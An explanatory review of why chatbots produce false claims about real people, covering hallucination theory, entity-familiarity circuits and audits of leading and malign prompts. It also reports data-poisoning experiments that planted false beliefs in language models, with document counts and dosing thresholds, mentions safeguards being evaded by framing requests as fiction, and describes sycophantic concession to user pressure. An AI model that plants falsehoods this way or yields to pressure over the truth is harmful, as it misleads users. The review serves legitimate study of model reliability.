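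Real rebuttals repeat the claim they reject, unlike Krestnikov's correct solutions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes how a frequent association can lead a model to ignore the word "not". For example, a model asked whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity may choose Einstein because its training data links him to relativity so often. Eight model configurations had error rates from 2.5% to 37% on questions about such pairs of scientists.

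The study also includes a mathematical argument that the odds of the wrong answer rise with the frequency of the misleading association. It relies on the assumption that details in the question do not shift the balance between the two candidates. That is a strong assumption, since all eight configurations answered most questions correctly and so must have used the "not" to some extent.

A model can also learn both an accusation and its rebuttal, and produce whichever fits the surrounding text. For example, it may continue a partisan attack with the accusation and a fact-check with the rebuttal. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *Believe It or Not*, after training a model on documents containing a false law of gravity. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained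 it. A chatbot might likewise refute a rumour when asked to check it, yet include the rumour in a biography.

### Falsehoods that researchers planted

It is hard to know which text an ordinary chatbot learned a claim from. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a false claim in the training data and comparing the model's answers before and after it is trained on that data.

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that had already finished its normal training. For each claim, another language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The documents averaged about 500 tokens and cost roughly $80 per claim to generate. The researchers mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture.

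| Kind of claim | Planted example (all false) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's corpus ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, though the original model often already favoured such claims |
| Event before the corpus ended | A leading golfer turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Took hold and mostly survived challenges |
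| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Took hold and mostly survived challenges |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge |

The researchers also varied the number of documents, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000. The model usually began to adopt the false claims at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Repeating a smaller set of documents many times also worked for the more plausible claims. But for one implausible claim, replacing 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones cut the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

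Once the model had learned a plausible false claim, it was hard to correct. Telling the model that it had been trained on something false and should rely on common sense lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. Most of the claims also survived a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Extra reasoning did not help much either. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B, which is designed to reason before answering, switched sides partway through its reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check for false claims learned in training.

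Models also applied the planted claims in new contexts and languages. A model trained to give the wrong oven temperature for cakes used that temperature when writing software for a smart oven. Models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Larger models were at least as susceptible as smaller ones in the same family.

False claims that the researchers put in the system prompt were much less durable, and models often abandoned them under pressure. Applying pressure may therefore help distinguish prompted falsehoods from learned ones, but developers can make the two harder to tell apart. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept facts supplied inside a special tag in the prompt. The model's rate of accepting new false facts rose from 9% to 86% after training on 10,000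 other facts. Measurements of its internal activity then gave similar results for these facts and for ones planted through training.

### Warning labels and trusted sources

Fact-checkers and social media platforms often attach warnings to false claims, but these warnings may not protect a model trained on the text. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to the top of every planted document, stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both notices made training on obviously false claims less effective, but made little or no difference for more plausible ones. The model could classify the documents as false when asked directly, yet training on them still changed its answers.

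The researchers succeeded with a different kind of label. They trained the model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the facts were true, even though they were false. After they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They think the model learned the claims as part of a role and not as facts about the world. The instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

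These results suggest that a model can still learn a false claim from a post when a platform puts a "disputed" label above it and leaves the post unchanged. They are less relevant to proper fact-checks, because each labelled document in the experiment went on to support the false claim at length, whereas a fact-check argues against the claim and usually supplies the true account. The results don't show that publishing a correction teaches models the original falsehood.

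The apparent authority of a source also made little difference. The researchers rewrote the planted documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the false claims were learned about equally well in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect somewhat on some tests. Stating the claim clearly and consistently across documents mattered more. However, the planted documents were not set against a similar number of equally detailed rebuttals, so the experiment does not show whether authority matters when sources conflict. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that it can.

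### Medical misinformation in a full training corpus

Slocum's team added their documents after the model's main training, whereas Alber, Yang and colleagues put false medical text in the training data from the start (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). They altered The Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Standard medical tests did not reveal the damage, because the altered models scored about as well as the unaltered ones.

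A million tokens is also near the amount at which Slocum's planted claims began to have an effect, but the effect of the false medical articles was much weaker. One likely reason is that they made up only one part in 100,000 of the corpus. The Pile also contains a great deal of accurate writing about vaccines. Together, the two studies suggest that the result depends on how much the rest of the corpus contradicts the false documents, as well as on their number and share.

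In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts in a model by editing its weights directly. Because they changed a model that was already trained, their work cannot show how much false text a training corpus would need to have the same effect.

### What the experiments leave open about politicians

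The experiments establish that training on false text can cause false answers, but not how much of it would make a model repeat a rumour about a senator. The claims in Slocum's experiments included a false result for a 2022 referendum on abortion in Kansas, but none of the published examples involves an accusation of wrongdoing against a politician. Commercial chatbots may also have been trained to be cautious about accusations against real people, which could suppress a learned claim or at least add a qualification to it.

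The amount of text that could contradict a false claim varies greatly from person to person. Slocum and colleagues found that a planted claim took hold more easily if the original model already assigned it a fairly high probability. This suggests that a plausible lie would have an advantage over an outlandish one. It also suggests that a false claim about a town councillor would usually need less text to take hold than one about a president, because the corpus contains little about the councillor to contradict it.

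Perhaps ordinary rumours rarely produce thousands of varied documents that all agree. Coordinated publishers can produce them more easily, as the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites does. A chatbot may also find such pages through a search, as well as learning from them in training.

### Text that was true when written

Some false claims that models learn were true when they were published. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists outdated training data as a separate cause of error. Selecting the text carefully cannot prevent errors about things that change after the corpus ends.

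A model can repeat an outdated claim even when its training data includes the newer fact. Suppose Varnholt was mayor for eight years and her successor took office two months before the training data ends. Thousands of articles would call Varnholt the mayor, compared with perhaps a few dozen for the successor. If the model gives too little weight to dates, it is likely to name Varnholt as the current mayor. Criminal cases pose a similar problem, because an arrest may receive far more coverage than the decision months later to drop the charges.

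A model may also favour what used to be true over news of a surprising change. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events from after Llama's training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and trained the model on text containing the false claim that they had not happened. Even before this training, the model's answers often favoured the false version. The training also reduced the model's useful caution about recent events. When asked open questions about these events, it had declined about half the time because they were too recent, but after the training it declined only about 20% of the time.

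Outdated claims are easier to diagnose than most other false claims because an investigator can check whether the answer was true before the model's cutoff date. Web search can often supply the newer fact. Correcting the old articles would achieve little because many of them contain no error.

### Signs of a learned falsehood

If a claim was common and consistent in the corpus, the model should repeat it with much the same details each time. Invented details tend to vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. Alansari and Luqman note that methods based on uncertainty often miss errors that a model makes with high confidence, which can easily include learned falsehoods. But a guess can be consistent too. A model that has learned nothing about a British minister's education might answer "Oxford" every time because so many ministers went there. And a learned falsehood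 may appear in only some answers if the corpus contains conflicting accounts. With the 70 true and 30 false articles about Varnholt, a model that matched those frequencies would mention the theft in only about 30% of its answers at temperature 1.

If models from different companies make the same false claim, that is further evidence that they learned it from training data, because their corpora share much of the public web. Lin and colleagues used this reasoning when they found that GPT-Neo/J had similar weaknesses to GPT-3. Chatbots with web search switched on may agree only because they fetched the same page, so a tester should compare them with search switched off. Even then, models can share a stereotyped guess like "Oxford".

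The most direct sign that a model learned a false claim from its training data is matching text from before the model's cutoff date, which investigators can look for if the corpus is searchable. The match should include the claim's distinctive details, such as the sum of money or the name of the accuser. Even then, a match shows only that the model could have learned the claim there. A vague statement such as "the mayor resigned over expenses" fits so many real stories that a model could produce it about Varnholt without having learned it from the one article that made the same false claim.

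## Claims the model makes up

Kalai and colleagues' proof that even training on error-free text leads to errors applies to base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training.

### Why true text still leads to errors

The proof compares writing statements with sorting them into valid statements and errors. In the sorting test, half of the statements are valid and appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are random plausible errors. A language model can take this test without extra training because it already gives every statement a probability. It accepts statements with a probability above a cut-off and rejects the others.

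Writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting. A model that rarely writes errors must give them very little probability, which would also let it reject them in the test. So if a model can't tell valid statements of some kind from errors, it will write errors of that kind. The bound, as printed in *Nature*, is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's output is an error.
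- err_iiv is the share of the sorting test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors. The cut-off for accepting a statement is 1/|E|.
- δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that they make up.

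The first stage of training tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability up or down would reduce its training penalty.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can fail the test. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among all the errors. But the model accepts an error only if it gives it a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so it writes that error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test. The second is rejecting valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up 20% of real text and therefore 10% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. Valid statements can account for a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of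 the 20% goes to errors.

In a simple example, people mention everyone's birthday equally often, but the corpus omits 20% of the birthdays. The model has learned the others and, without the option of saying "I don't know", spreads its guesses for each missing person evenly over 365 days. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. Every date for a missing person falls just below the cut-off, so the model rejects them all. It is wrong only about the true dates, which make up 10% of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.10 − 0.003, or 19.7%. The model's actual rate of false birthdays is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

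This bound doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has accused a particular senator of fraud. Such a question has one valid answer and one error, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the right-hand side can't usefully rise above zero. Under a separate theorem from Kalai and colleagues, when each question has two possible answers and exactly one is right, a model errs at least as often as the best sorter that a model of its type could provide.

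### Facts that appear only once

Developers rarely know which facts their corpus is missing, but they can estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full version, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

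err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance and shrinks as the corpus grows. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the model must get at least 18.9% wrong. With a million examples, that minimum falls to 7.7%.

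In the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, the errors come from facts that the corpus never contained. The number of facts seen once only indicates how many facts are missing, so the result does not mean that models get wrong the facts they have seen once. The supplement also describes an algorithm that memorises everything it has seen, including facts seen once, and guesses evenly about the rest, with an error rate close to the bound.

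The theorem assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one doesn't help with another. If a birthday doesn't appear in the corpus, someone could pick it at random after training and the model would be the same, so no training method can beat chance on such a question.

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or the capital of France wrong, because both appear many times in their training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that facts in obituaries and town meeting notes may appear only once in that data. Much of the accurate information about a local politician comes from records like these.

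This account explains invented references less well. Authors, publishers and other researchers mention a publication many times, so few publications should appear only once in the training data, yet chatbots have often made up books and articles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why later training doesn't remove the problem

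These theorems don't make false claims inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of real text, but a chatbot doesn't need to model real text well. Later training can therefore teach a model to decline to answer, although most tests still reward guessing.

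DeepSeek-V3 had been through this later training when it gave three wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January) for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn.

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers questioned 57 models on 200 invented microbe species and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown one. The best model, gpt-5-nano, invented an answer 0.5% of the time, and the worst, the much smaller llama-3.2-3b-instruct, did so 92% of the time. Whether someone gets a false claim about an obscure councillor may therefore depend more on which chatbot they ask than on what the training data contains.

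### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns, called features, that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

Researchers asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features inside the models were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smallest model, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

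The researchers then varied the strength of these features to see how the answers changed. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma model declined almost every question about unknown names, and in one example it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. The model declined far less often when they removed the feature from its weights. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent a detail about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

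Anthropic reported a related mechanism in its model Claude in 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, Claude has a default circuit that makes it decline to answer, and recognising a name suppresses that circuit. The mechanism failed when the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude declined without any intervention when they asked about a less famous author.

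The Anthropic team's changes were much larger than the features' normal activity, so this circuit is probably only part of the explanation.

### Are famous people at greater risk?

Suppose a user asks about a senator's arrest that never happened. The senator's name is familiar from the training data, which may keep the model from answering "I don't know". The training data contains no account of the arrest, but it probably contains no denial either, because journalists seldom report that somebody was not arrested. The model may then make up an arrest that would be plausible for a senator.

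The experiments did not include questions about invented events in real people's lives, so it is an inference that the mechanism endangers famous people in this way. VentureBeat makes a similar inference, suggesting that the mechanism explains why models can be confidently wrong about well-known figures while declining questions about obscure ones. But a model that has learned a lot about a senator might also be better at recognising that an invented arrest doesn't fit the other information.

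Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models about famous, obscure and invented names. The models' internal activity before they began to answer distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model. Yet under a strict grader, the largest model was right in all five attempts for only 19 of 42 famous athletes. A grader that tolerated omissions passed 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

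Recognising a name is much easier for a model than getting the facts right. But these models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses, even though a third of the questions were about people who don't exist. Since they almost never declined even for invented people, a familiar name can't have been what stopped them from declining, so the study supports only half of the argument.

The other half has better support. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) used Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model that does decline to answer. Shifting the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%. Shifting it towards "familiar" cut refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero.

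In ordinary use, fame seems to lead to more errors in some models but not others. *Beyond Questions (2026)* measured the share of models' claims about a subject that were correct. For GPT-5.4, this share fell from 69% for the least popular subjects to 62% for the most popular, though the model recalled more of the facts it should have known. For DeepSeek V3.2, it rose from 37% to 48%. Of the two, only GPT-5.4 fits the idea that familiarity makes a model more likely to say too much.

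Perhaps the closest test to the senator's arrest is *PhantomBench (2026)*, which uses questions about things that don't exist. Models often answered correctly when asked whether the thing existed, but made up details when the question assumed that it did. The questions covered invented terms and entities, though, not invented events in a famous person's life. A direct test would compare how often a model accepts the same false event when it is attached to a famous name and to an unknown one.

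### Confusing the culprit with somebody else

ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty parties in a bribery scandal. Hood had once worked for a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank, and he alerted the authorities to the bribes, which were paid to foreign officials. Prosecutors never charged him. In 2023 his lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation.

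Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had spent years reporting on criminal trials. When he asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself in 2024, it falsely described him as the culprit in crimes he had covered.

Both answers give a real person the wrong role in real events. An article about a bribery scandal may name the whistleblower in the same paragraph as the people who paid the bribes. A court reporter's byline appears on many stories about serious crimes. In both cases, the name and the offence repeatedly appear together, and a model can learn that association more easily than the few words that explain who did what. This is a likely explanation of both errors, but it isn't based on tracing how the model produced either answer.

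ChatGPT's ordinary users could not search the web when Hood's complaint arose, so retrieved text is an unlikely cause. Copilot did search the web, and it may have found Bernklau's own articles and misinterpreted his byline. In that case, the error arose when the model processed those articles rather than from its training.

A model that has learned each person's role may still mix people up, as the models in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* did with similar scientists.

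Sometimes a chatbot describes the wrong person. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You (2026)* found that some models always produced a confident biography, even when it described somebody else, while others often declined to give one. The three models in *When the Text Is Silent (2026)* reliably matched slightly misspelt names to the famous person. This helps a user who makes a typing error, but it could harm a private citizen whose name is one letter away from that of a convicted politician.

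### Are these errors learned or made up?

If no article ever accused Hood of bribery, then ChatGPT fabricated the claim. But it presumably based the claim on something true that it had learned, which is that Hood was connected with the scandal.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago", where he began his political career. A model can use this connection to answer a question about his career correctly, but it may also use it to say falsely that he was born there rather than in Honolulu.

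The researchers asked two open models simple factual questions, then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question. If a wrong answer changed more than correct answers did on average, they attributed it to associations the models had learned with the name. If it changed less, they treated it as a guess with little connection to the subject.

| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least popular subjects | Most popular subjects |
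|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Wrong, driven by associations | 1% | 14% |
| Wrong, other guesses | 94% | 34% |

Associations therefore caused about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects and 29% of those on the most popular. Errors were less likely overall for popular subjects, but errors caused by associations were much more likely.

Errors driven by associations are also harder to prevent. Inside the model they look much like correct recall, and detectors that read its internal activity scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the other guesses. After the model was trained to decline, it did so for 82% of the other guesses but only 33% of the errors driven by associations.

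It makes sense to call the Hood error made up, because there is no false article to correct or remove. But teaching the model to say "I don't know", the usual remedy for fabrication, may work poorly on this error. Training the model on the correct answer might help, or adding more text that states Hood's role clearly. The percentages come from fairly small models answering questions about matters such as birthplaces, so it is uncertain how well they apply to accusations in a large commercial chatbot.

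### Signs of a fabrication

Invented details tend to vary between models and between answers from the same model. When Kalai and colleagues asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university. No title or year was right. If several chatbots repeat the same accusation against a politician but give different dates, places and victims, the models may have learned the accusation from training data and invented the details.

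Some researchers define fabrication partly by how unstable the answers are. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation, another word for fabrication, as answering without enough knowledge, so that the answers are arbitrary or contradict each other when the model repeats the task. Checking only for contradictions will miss fabrications that the model repeats consistently.

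Models may well make up false claims about public figures. *The Alignment Paradox (2026)*, which argues that later training makes confident errors more common, examined wrong answers to which models gave a probability of at least 95%. With ordinary sampling, at least 19 in 20 answers to such a question would begin with the same mistake. In Mistral-7B, the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among the possible first tokens for obscure facts and sixth for better-known ones. Asking again would rarely produce the correct answer in either case.

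Repeating a question is still worthwhile, but consistent answers don't rule out fabrication. A model can confuse roles as consistently as it repeats a stereotyped guess like "Oxford". If its weights strongly connect a whistleblower's name with bribery, it may name that person as the culprit every time. Operators can also make a random guess look stable by setting the temperature to zero.

Citations to sources that don't exist are stronger evidence of fabrication, because a model can't have learned a claim from an article that nobody wrote. When Gemma supplied links to non-existent news stories about Senator Blackburn, at least the links were almost certainly fabricated. Before concluding that an article never existed, an investigator should check web archives and the newspaper's own records, because a real article may have moved or disappeared.

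If a chatbot cites an article that does not exist, this shows only that the citation is false. The chatbot may have learned a rumour from its training data and then invented a report in a respectable newspaper to support it. Chatbots also attach invented claims to real articles that do not contain them, so checking a citation requires reading the article as well as confirming that the link works.

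## Claims drawn out by the user's prompt

A few words in a question can determine whether a chatbot makes a false claim about a politician. A chatbot may correctly explain why Ilse Varnholt, the invented mayor, left the hospital charity, but still describe a theft if a user asks how much she stole. Earlier messages in the conversation can also lead to a false claim, so a screenshot of the last question may leave out the words that prompted it.

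### From a neutral question to a request for false copy

| Prompt | Example | Why it can produce a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Why did Varnholt leave the charity?" | The wording adds nothing false, so any error has another cause |
| Leading question | "How much did Varnholt steal from the charity?" | The model continues from the premise |
| Pressure over several turns | "You're wrong. Everyone in town knows she took it." | Training on feedback may have rewarded agreement |
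| Role-play | "Play a rival candidate attacking Varnholt." | A character's claims need not be true |
| Request for false copy | "Write a news report that Varnholt robbed the charity." | The model has learned to follow instructions |

A leading question can draw out a false claim because the model's answer tends to follow what usually comes after such questions in its training text. People seldom ask how much somebody stole unless there was a theft, so the model is more likely to give a sum of money than a correction. *PhantomBench* found the same pattern in questions about things that don't exist.

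Pressure from a user over several turns exploits the sycophancy that models can learn from feedback. The effect also compounds, because the chatbot's own replies become part of the text it continues. After a concession that some money "may have gone missing", an answer about where the money went fits the conversation better than a retraction.

A follow-up message can also improve an answer. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert quoted in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources and summarise them. This asks for a check without suggesting the result. It is more likely to help a chatbot that can search the web than one relying on a falsehood it learned in training.

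A user who asks for role-play or false copy knows that the text is invented and isn't asking the chatbot for facts. The user may be a novelist or a satirist. The harm comes when somebody shares the text without the request that produced it. People trying to get around a chatbot's safeguards often combine these approaches, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction.

Users can influence an answer without meaning to, even by their choice of language. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

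### Comparing the prompt with a neutral one

A plain measure of steering compares how often the false claim appears under two wordings:

steering effect = rate under the actual prompt − rate under a neutral prompt

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot 100 times how much Varnholt stole, and 62 of the answers contain the false claim that she stole. When the tester asks 100 times why she left the charity, four answers contain that claim. The steering effect, which is the difference between the two rates, is 58 percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so most of the false answers to the first question are due to its wording.

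Another chatbot also accuses her in 62 of 100 answers to the leading question, but does so in 60 of 100 answers to the neutral one. Its steering effect is two points, with a standard error of about seven, so there is no evidence of steering. The false claim probably comes from the training data, a web page or the system prompt, or is a guess that the model makes consistently. Someone who saw only the leading question and one false answer could not tell these two chatbots apart.

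The result depends on the choice of neutral question. "Did Varnholt leave over a theft?" and "Why did Varnholt leave?" both take no side, but only the first mentions a theft. A tester should therefore publish the exact wording and both rates. The tester should also run the two sets of questions at the same time and with the same settings. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists new fact-checks, system updates, location and earlier conversations among the reasons a repeated test can give different results.

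The effect of a leading question can be negative, because a chatbot may identify a famous hoax when the question mentions it but repeat the false claim when the question is vaguer. The measure also does not show intent, since a resident who believes the rumour and a rival's aide who wants a damaging screenshot could type the same words.

### NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt

NewsGuard makes a similar comparison in its audits. It takes claims from its database of provable falsehoods and tests each one on a chatbot with three kinds of prompt. An *innocent* prompt asks about the claim neutrally. A *leading* prompt assumes the claim is true and asks for details. A *malign* prompt imitates someone who wants to spread the claim, usually by requesting a news story, script or social media post.

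*Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* (Blachez, 2026) reports an April audit that tested the French company's chatbot on ten false claims about the Iran war, in English and in French. An earlier audit, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), tested three voice chatbots on 20 claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports how often the voice chatbots repeated falsehoods for each kind of prompt.

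| Chatbot | Innocent | Leading | Malign | Leading minus innocent | Malign minus innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Chat, English | 10% | 60% | 80% | 50 points | 70 points |
| Le Chat, French | 10% | 70% | 90% | 60 points | 80 points |
| ChatGPT Voice | 5% | 10% | 50% | 5 points | 45 points |
| Gemini Live | 5% | 20% | 45% | 15 points | 40 points |
| Alexa+ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

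The voice audit's opening sentence swaps the malign rates for ChatGPT and Gemini. The table lists them in the only order that fits the audit's totals of 13 and 14 false answers out of 60. The voice chatbots were tested on different claims from Le Chat, so the table doesn't establish that they are harder to steer than Le Chat. It does show that how easily a leading question sways a chatbot is separate from how willing it is to write false copy. ChatGPT Voice repeated only one more claim under leading prompts than under innocent ones, but it wrote scripts for half of the claims.

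Le Chat's figures come from only ten claims for each kind of prompt. With one failure in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The rise from one failure to six is large enough to take seriously, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The individual claims are more informative about causes. Le Chat failed on only one innocent prompt in English, when it confirmed a false story that German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had bought a plane. It also confirmed the story under the leading prompt, and cited an imitation news site registered a day before the story appeared there. The leading wording made no difference, so the web page is a much better explanation. Le Chat repeated another false story, about a disease outbreak on a French warship, under the leading prompt but not the innocent one. It cited a site in the pro-Kremlin Pravda network,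 so the wording and the web page probably both contributed.

The kinds of prompt are not always easy to tell apart. The Decoder's *Mistral's Le Chat spreads Iran war disinformation* uses a question about whether Merz bought the plane because of the war as an example of a leading question. Many people would call that a neutral question with an unfortunate detail, so NewsGuard's leading prompts may vary considerably in how strongly they lead.

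Ordinary prompts can produce false answers more often than malign ones. In late April 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on ten false claims from Russian sources and ten from pro-Iranian ones. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) groups the innocent and leading prompts together as those of "typical" users. On the Russian claims, Claude gave false information for three of 20 typical prompts and two of ten malign ones. On the pro-Iranian claims, it did so for four of 20 typical prompts and none of the malign ones. A chatbot can refuse a request for propaganda yet still repeat a false story when an ordinary user asks about it.

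In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false political narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them. They asked the chatbots whether each claimed event had happened and, in a separate question, why it had happened. The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

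NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. The published results show that chatbots often resist false premises, but they do not separate the neutral questions from the leading ones, so they do not show how much the premises raised the error rate.

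### Do these prompts inflate the total?

NewsGuard's overall figure for Le Chat in English is 50%, the average of 10%, 60% and 80%. Critics object that leading and malign prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. Google similarly objected that the questions in the NPR test were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use.

NewsGuard replies that the choice of prompts is "a feature, not a bug", because people use chatbots in these ways. Some users want their assumptions confirmed, some activists cite the answers to leading questions as evidence, and propagandists use chatbots to write false stories in bulk.

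This is a good reason to test all three kinds of prompt, but not to give each a third of the weight. NewsGuard gives no estimate of how common each kind is. Suppose that 90% of real questions about such claims are innocent, 9% are leading and 1% are malign. Le Chat's overall rate would then be

0.90 × 10% + 0.09 × 60% + 0.01 × 80% = 15.2%

If the shares of prompts were 60%, 35% and 5%, the total would be 31%. The total therefore depends as much on the mix of prompts as on the chatbot. The malign rate also measures something different from the other rates, because a propagandist who receives a false article has not been misinformed.

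In *Misinformed AI*, the commentator Lacombled points out that the 80% figure applies to malicious instructions, and that NewsGuard sells services against disinformation. Such a company benefits from alarming totals. Publishing the rates for each kind of prompt largely resolves the complaint about weighting, because readers can apply their own weights.

The criticism applies less to comparisons over time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the average false information rate for ten leading chatbots rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports an average above 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. If the mix of prompts stayed the same, it can't explain these changes, but a change in the difficulty of the claims could.

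### Confident users and short answers

A user's tone can matter even when the claim stays the same. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) presented 17 models with false or controversial claims in English, French and Spanish. They introduced the claims in an unsure tone ("Could it be true that..."), a confident one ("Many people seem to agree that...") or a very confident one ("I firmly believe that...").

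The user's confidence significantly affected ten of the 17 models, reducing their accuracy in debunking claims by up to 15%. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Max and Gemma 3 27B were especially vulnerable, while Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 4 Maverick were much less vulnerable. Models may therefore be least likely to correct the people most convinced of a rumour.

Asking for short answers had a similar effect. The researchers put instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" in the system prompt and compared the results with those from neutral instructions. Eleven of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. The instruction came from the operator here, but users often ask for short answers too.

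The researchers suggest that short answers leave too little room to explain why a claim is false. This is plausible for complicated claims but probably not the whole reason, since a model asked "How much did Varnholt steal?" could answer "Nothing", which is as short as naming a sum of money.

One question in *Phare* falsely assumes that a country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins an election, and asks which country it is. The sample false answer names Italy, describes a secret agreement between the two countries' leaders and cites *Le Monde*. The researchers drew such questions from satire and other unreliable material, partly because models might have been trained on it. A false answer could therefore reflect a combination of the leading question, satire learned as fact and details the model invented.

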